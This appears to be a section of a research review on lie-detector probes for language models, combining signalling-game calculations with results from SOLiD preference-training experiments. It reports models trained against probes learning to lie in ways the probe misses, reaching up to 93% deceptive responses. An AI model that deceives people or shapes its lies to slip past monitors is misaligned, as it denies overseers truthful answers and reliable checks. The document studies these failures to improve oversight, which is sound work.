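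Whether the 70B role-play probe meets the required rate depends on its false-alarm rate, which has not been measured. The normal estimate of 2.7% is low enough for a bias of 0.1 but too high for 0.2. The concave limit of 6.7% is too high for both. Testing the probe on honest answers in the same role-play scenarios would provide the missing measurement and settle the question.

A receiver who only accepts or rejects statements also gets less than the upper bound. In the earlier example, with 1% lies and K = 9.9, the formula q = β − αK makes the sycophancy probe equivalent to an error-free detector with q = 0.77. The 70B role-play probe is equivalent to one with q = 0.46 if its false-alarm rate is 2.7%. The 8B role-play probe is of no use to this receiver, who does better by accepting every statement than by following the probe.

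### Inputs that the probe papers do not measure

The papers in the table don't measure the sender's bias, what she gains from an uncaught lie, what she loses from a caught one, or whether she knows q, so the verdicts above rest on values chosen for illustration. If we still treat the bound as an error-free q, we can calculate how far each input can move before the verdict changes.

| Result | Largest gain from a lie, relative to the loss if caught | Largest bias | Lowest μ at which Min and Ederer's receiver benefits |
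|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goals, 94% | 15 | 0.16 | 6% |
| Sycophancy, 86% | 6.3 (4.6 to 8.7) | 0.20 (0.19 to 0.22) | 12% (9% to 15%) |
| Role-play, 70B, 69% to 73% | 2.2 to 2.7 | 0.24 | 21% to 24% |
| Role-play, 8B, 7% | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.12) | 0.13 (0.09 to 0.15) | 48% (47% to 49%) |

The seller's gain from a believed lie is 1.5 times her loss from a caught one. If a believed lie paid 15 instead of 10, the ratio would be 2.75 and the 70B role-play probe would no longer deter her. The sycophancy probe would deter her until a believed lie paid about 29. The 8B role-play probe deters her only if a believed lie pays no more than 4.3, barely above the 4 she gets for honesty. A fine of 10 for each caught lie would halve the required q to 30%, but the 8B probe would still fall far short.

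These payoffs should also include an honest sender's loss from a false alarm. If a wrongly flagged seller again ends up with −30, the 70B role-play probe needs a hit rate of at least 69% at a 2.7% false-alarm rate, and it achieves 73.2%. At a 6.7% false-alarm rate, it would need 83%.

**Bias.** A better probe doesn't always support full honesty at a larger bias. The upper limit on q falls as the bias grows, so the hidden-goal probe can support full honesty only up to a bias of 0.16, while the weaker 70B role-play probe can support it up to 0.24. Nobody has a scale for measuring a language model's bias, and choosing 0.1 or 0.2 changes whether the hidden-goal probe and the 8B role-play probe can support full honesty. Vague statements or an outside penalty remove the upper limit, and the better probe is then at least as good at every bias.

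**Knowledge of q.** If the seller believes that the 8B role-play probe catches 72% of lies (q = 0.72), she expects 2.8 from lying, so she tells the truth and gets 4. If she wrongly believes that the sycophancy probe catches only half of lies, she expects 5 from lying, so she lies. The probe then catches most of her lies but deters none of them.

In Min and Ederer's game, the receiver does better when the sender doesn't know about the detector. Take 600 cases with μ = 1/3 and a detector that catches a lie with probability q = 0.86 and never flags a true statement. A sender who doesn't know about the detector tells 200 lies, of which it misses about 27, so the receiver is right 573 times. If she knows q and adjusts, he is right only 528 times. An operator who wants to deter lies therefore has a reason to announce the hit rate, while one who wants to catch them may prefer to keep it secret.

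## Training experiments with detectors of known accuracy

The economic models take the payoffs and the detection probability as given and predict what the sender will do. In two sets of experiments, researchers similarly fixed the rewards for truths, caught lies and uncaught lies and chose the probe's hit rate. They then trained language models under those conditions and counted how often the models lied afterwards.

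### How SOLiD works

Companies often train chatbots on preferences. A labeller compares two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like the preferred one. A labeller who believes a lie may prefer it to the truth, so this training can teach a model to lie.

Cundy and Gleave tested a remedy called Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD). A probe scores each response. Flagged responses go to an expensive labeller who recognises lies, and the rest go to a cheap one who prefers a lie if nothing reveals it. Cundy and Gleave simulated both labellers with fixed rewards of 2 for an uncaught lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a caught lie. A truthful response earns 1 even if the probe flags it, because the expensive labeller recognises that it is truthful.

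These rewards determine how often a lie beats the truth in a comparison:

P(lie preferred) = e^R / (e^R + e)

where R is the reward for the lie. An uncaught lie wins 73% of the time and a caught lie 12%. (Cundy and Gleave give 5% for the caught lie, but their rewards imply 12%.)

The data come from DolusChat, a set of conversations written by large commercial models. Each conversation opens with a list of facts, at least one of them awkward. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The dataset supplies two responses, one that admits the problem and one that denies it. Cundy and Gleave used 2,925 of the conversations to fit the probe, 325 to set its threshold, 58,500 for preference training and 3,250 for the final test.

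They first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to imitate the preferred responses, which gave them a reference model. They then continued with one of two algorithms:

- **GRPO** uses a reward model, a second network that learns from the labellers' choices to score any response. The language model writes eight responses to each prompt, and training makes the ones with above-average scores more likely. The model can therefore discover lies that score well.
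- **DPO** trains directly on the ready-made pairs. The model writes nothing of its own during training, so it has little chance to explore.

Both algorithms penalize the trained model for moving away from the reference model. The probe's score affects training only through the labels.

### The threshold that a fixed hit rate predicts

If the probe catches each lie with probability q, a lie earns 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q on average. Honesty earns 1, so it has the higher average reward when q is above 1/3. Cundy and Gleave use the same expression for a model that doesn't adapt to the detector.

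The threshold calculated from the labels is slightly higher. A lie wins a comparison with probability 0.731(1 − q) + 0.119q, which falls to one half at q = 0.38. Above that value, labellers prefer the truth more often than not.

Both thresholds are lower than any hit rate in the main experiments. With 325 threshold-setting examples, Cundy and Gleave couldn't choose hit rates below about 50% to 60%, and the follow-up study used rates from 60% to 99%. The fixed-rate model therefore predicts honesty in every run.

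### Deception after training

With GRPO, the prediction failed at the lower hit rates. The trained model lied in more than 85% of its responses when the probe's hit rate was below roughly 70%, and was mostly honest at higher rates. Cundy and Gleave give different values for this threshold, between 60% and 75%. With DPO, deception rose only gradually as the hit rate fell and stayed below 25% at realistic hit rates.

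In 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues published a follow-up with Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion. They kept the rewards and the dataset but replaced GRPO with a variant called CISPO. They also adjusted the penalty during training so that models of every size moved about equally far from their reference models.

Deception fell substantially at every model size only when the hit rate was 90% or more. At a 99% hit rate, undetected deception was still 34% for the smallest Llama model and 14% for the largest. Undetected deception clearly declined with model size at hit rates of 80% and above, but the trend was uncertain at lower hit rates.

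The table compares individual runs with the prediction. In the last two rows, both the probe and the model were trained on responses that the models themselves had written.

| Algorithm | Parameters | Hit rate | Average reward for a lie | Comparisons a lie should win | Deceptive responses after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 billion | 57% | 0.29 | 38% | 93% |
| GRPO | 8 billion | 95% | −0.85 | 15% | 8% |
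| DPO | 8 billion | 82% | −0.46 | 23% | 15% |
| CISPO | 8 billion | 70% | −0.10 | 30% | 74% |
| CISPO, own text | 8 billion | 64% | 0.08 | 34% | 84% |
| CISPO, own text | 70 billion | 60% | 0.20 | 36% | 78% |

In all six runs, lying should have earned less reward than telling the truth, but in four of them the model ended up lying most of the time.

The 34% and 14% include some lies that the training probe would have caught. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a lie as undetected if its score is below 0.999, whatever threshold they used in training. In the 2025 study, a threshold of 0.999 caught about 80% of the lies in the dataset, so training at a 99% hit rate requires a lower threshold.

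GPT-4o judged which responses were deceptive, and it agreed with a person on 86% of 50 responses. If it labeled 14% of truthful responses deceptive, matching its rate of disagreement with the person, a completely honest model would appear to deceive 14% of the time. The figure for the largest model also comes from a single training run and 200 test prompts, and the sample size alone gives a margin of about 5 percentage points either way. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the largest model still lies. But the judge's errors can't explain deception rates of 74% or 84%.

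The choice of judge also affects comparisons between the two studies. The follow-up's judge used stricter instructions that count more omissions as deceptive. Under the 2025 instructions, the 74% in the table would be 57.5%. The two sets of instructions led to different verdicts on 33 of those responses, and a person who didn't know which instructions had produced which verdict agreed with the stricter ones on 28.

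### Lies that the probe misses

The calculation of 1/3 assumes that the probe catches the trained model's lies as often as the ones in the dataset. This wasn't true of the GRPO model that lied 93% of the time. Its training probe caught 57% of the dataset's lies, but almost all of the model's own responses scored below the threshold, so its lies almost always earned 2, twice as much as the truth.

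Under these rewards, a model that can't tell which lies the probe will catch does best by being honest whenever the hit rate is above 1/3. A model that can always identify a lie the probe will miss does best by lying at any hit rate below 100%. The observed switch between lying and honesty, at hit rates of 60% to 90%, falls between these thresholds. When the probe catches 70% of the dataset's lies, the model only has to find lies that the probe catches less than a third of the time to do better by lying.

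Such lies occur even before this training. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that, at the threshold in use, the probe flagged only 9% of the 8-billion-parameter model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the 70-billion-parameter model's. At those rates, a lie would receive an average reward of 1.73 or 1.94, respectively. Some of the missed responses may not count as lies, though, since several disclose the awkward fact almost as plainly as the truthful version does.

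The lies might also appear undetected only because the probe reads the original model's activations, even when it scores the trained model's responses. To test this, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a new probe on the trained model's activations, for the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models. The rates of undetected deception didn't change beyond the normal variation between runs.

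However, many of the GRPO model's lies scored well above the dataset's truthful responses, though still below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught them but also produced more false alarms.

### A reward model that misses the incentive

In the GRPO and CISPO runs, the language model receives no labels after the imitation stage. It learns about the probe's misses only through the reward model, which learns them from examples. With 58,500 pairs, the reward model has about 25,000 missed lies to learn from at a hit rate of 57%, and about 2,900 at 95%. In the follow-up's slightly smaller set, it has about 550 at 99%.

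Cundy and Gleave tested how much this mattered by training a stronger reward model on the true rewards instead of the labellers' noisy choices. The switch to honesty then required a hit rate of about 75% instead of about 60%, so a reward model that represented the incentives more accurately led to more lying.

The stronger reward model also scored uncaught lies less accurately as they became rarer. It gave roughly the right reward to about 70% of them at a hit rate of 60%, 55% at a hit rate of 70%, 35% at 88% and almost none near 100%. The trained model's deception rate fell from about 90% at a hit rate of 70% to about 25% at 88%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's errors explain such a large drop on their own.

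Honesty at high hit rates may therefore depend on a shortage of data. At a hit rate of 95%, an uncaught lie still earns 2, and a larger dataset would contain more uncaught lies. Varying the number of preference pairs at a fixed hit rate would test this directly, but neither study did so.

### The starting model and the limit on change

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model already lied in 22% of test conversations before this training, typically when the context said that outsiders had taken control of the assistant and were forcing it to lie, or when the lie was harmless. In the follow-up, deception before training ranged from around 80% for the smallest models, which often make up facts, to below 20% for the largest. A small model that ends at 34% has therefore probably become much more honest.

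The penalty for moving away from the reference model preserves some of its behaviour. It is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different responses have changed. In an idealised version of the training, a penalty coefficient κ and a reward gap of 1 give

new odds of an uncaught lie = old odds × e^(1/κ)

where the odds compare an uncaught lie with the truth. Suppose that the reference model tells an uncaught lie one time in ten and is otherwise truthful. With κ = 0.5 the odds rise 7.4-fold and the model ends up lying 45% of the time. With κ = 0.1, the default in the 2025 study, it lies almost always.

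Cundy and Gleave found the same pattern at a hit rate of about 70%. With a coefficient below 0.05, about 90% of responses were undetected lies, and deception fell towards zero as the coefficient rose. At a hit rate of about 90%, the coefficient mattered much less. DPO models were honest with any coefficient.

Limiting how far training can move a model from its reference model can also keep a dishonest model from becoming honest. The follow-up aimed for a divergence of 0.15 from the reference model. The divergence between two models' responses can't be smaller than the divergence between their shares of deceptive responses. For the 8-billion-parameter model at a hit rate of 70%, the reference model was deceptive 47% of the time. If the 0.15 applies to whole responses, as the paper's formula implies, training could have raised that share to at most 74% or lowered it to no less than 21%.

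The observed share was 74%, so the limit might have prevented even more lying. But the match could be a coincidence. If the training code averages the divergence over tokens, the limit is much looser. Hollinsworth and colleagues also repeated their Llama runs with a fixed coefficient and found almost the same rates of undetected deception, even though the divergences were very different.

### Separating two of the explanations

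Hollinsworth and colleagues used regression to separate the reward model's influence on the trained model's rate of undetected deception from the reference model's influence. Their predictors were the reference model's own rate of undetected deception and an AUC, the chance that the reward model scores a random undetected lie above a random honest response. They put both predictors on the same scale and fitted a separate regression to each of 14 groups of runs.

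Both coefficients were positive in every group. In 12 groups, neither predictor clearly mattered more than the other. In the other two, the reward model clearly mattered more, and the reference model's coefficient was indistinguishable from zero. One of these two groups used a probe trained on the model's own text, and the other used one trained on simple true and false statements.

The result helps explain why larger models ended up more honest. Larger reference models lied less to begin with. This outweighed the effect of larger reward models, which had a stronger preference for undetected lies at hit rates up to 80% and so should have led to more deception.

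The regression is suggestive at best. Some groups contain fewer than ten runs, so failing to find a difference between the predictors doesn't show that they matter equally. The experiments didn't vary either predictor independently, and model size or the hit rate could affect both predictors and the outcome. The regression also leaves out the limit on change and any measure of how far the lies had shifted towards ones the probe misses.

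### False alarms when the probe comes from other data

The probes in the main runs had a big advantage because they had been trained on the same kind of conversation later used to train the models. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that, at a hit rate of 90%, these probes flagged 0.3% of honest Llama responses and 1.9% of honest Qwen responses.

Probes trained on other datasets did much worse at the same hit rate. For Llama, the false-alarm rate was 3.7% with a probe trained on MASK and 14% with one trained on simple factual statements. For Qwen, probes trained on MASK flagged between 43% and 67% of honest responses.

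Training a probe on text from other models can do similar damage. At high hit rates, the probe trained this way flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's truthful responses. Training it on the Llama model's own writing helped, but may not be enough for unfamiliar lies, since the detectors that Hopkins and colleagues tested had also learned from models' own lies.

False alarms don't change the rewards in standard SOLiD, because the expensive labeller clears honest responses. The condition for honesty is still q > 1/3, and at high hit rates the models trained with MASK probes ended up with about as little undetected deception as the others. But false alarms do give the expensive labeller more responses to review. If 10% of responses are lies and the hit rate is 90%, it has to review 11% of responses at a false-alarm rate of 1.9% and 48% at a rate of 43%.

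An operator who can review 48% of responses might not need the probe. Cundy and Gleave compare SOLiD with checking responses at random, using a calculation rather than an experiment. Random checks catch every kind of lie at a rate equal to the share of responses checked, so the model gains nothing by changing how it lies. Under these rewards, randomly checking more than a third of responses gives honesty a higher expected reward than lying. SOLiD does better when the probe is good and lies are rare, because randomly checking 11% of responses would leave the expected reward for lying far higher than for honesty.

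### Penalising every flag

SOLiD-Defer removes the expensive labeller from this stage and gives every flagged response a reward of −1, whether or not it is true. Cundy and Gleave calculate that with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, this saves 48,600 expensive reviews on 120,000 responses. An honest response then earns (1 − α) − α = 1 − 2α on average, and a lie still earns 2 − 3β. Honesty pays if

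β ≥ (1 + 2α)/3

| False-alarm rate α | Hit rate needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 34% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 67% | 78% |
| 98.5% | 99% |

The requirement is easy to meet unless the probe flags nearly everything. In the follow-up, SOLiD-Defer gave roughly the same results as the standard method, with 10% to 20% undetected deception at hit rates of 90% or more.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried SOLiD-Defer with a MASK probe that had a hit rate of 99% but flagged about half of all honest responses from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Deception was no higher than with the standard method. This is consistent with the formula, which requires a hit rate of 67%, well below the probe's. However, the labels are much noisier. A lie should win about 31% of comparisons under these conditions, compared with 13% under standard SOLiD, because a flagged truth and a flagged lie are equally likely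 to win.

In the 2025 study, one SOLiD-Defer model was much more deceptive at a hit rate of 95%, and Cundy and Gleave suggested that the reward model might have learned more about the probe from false alarms. The follow-up didn't reproduce this result, but it didn't test SOLiD-Defer on Qwen models, whose MASK probes had false-alarm rates approaching 100% at the highest hit rates. The formula predicts that honesty could stop earning more reward than deception at such high false-alarm rates.

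### How training differs from an equilibrium

These experiments test only how a model responds to fixed rewards. In an economic game the receiver responds too, but the simulated labellers never learn from experience. When the GRPO model lied in 93% of its responses and the probe missed almost all of those lies, the cheap labeller's rule still gave each uncaught lie a reward of 2. A receiver in one of the games would know how often the sender lies and would stop believing unflagged statements. This would reduce the reward for an uncaught lie, which would lower the required hit rate.

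The model isn't a perfectly rational sender either. It doesn't need to know the hit rate, because training simply makes highly rated responses more common. Training also stops after a set amount, whether or not a better strategy exists. The model's earlier behavior can affect the result, unlike in an equilibrium condition. It may keep lying because it lied before training, or stay honest because it never came across a profitable lie.

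Both studies also kept the detector fixed. In practice, an operator who noticed that many lies now scored just below the threshold could lower it or train a new probe, and the model could adapt again in the next round of training. Neither study ran a second round, so a hit rate that produced an honest model once may not do so when the operator and the model keep adjusting.
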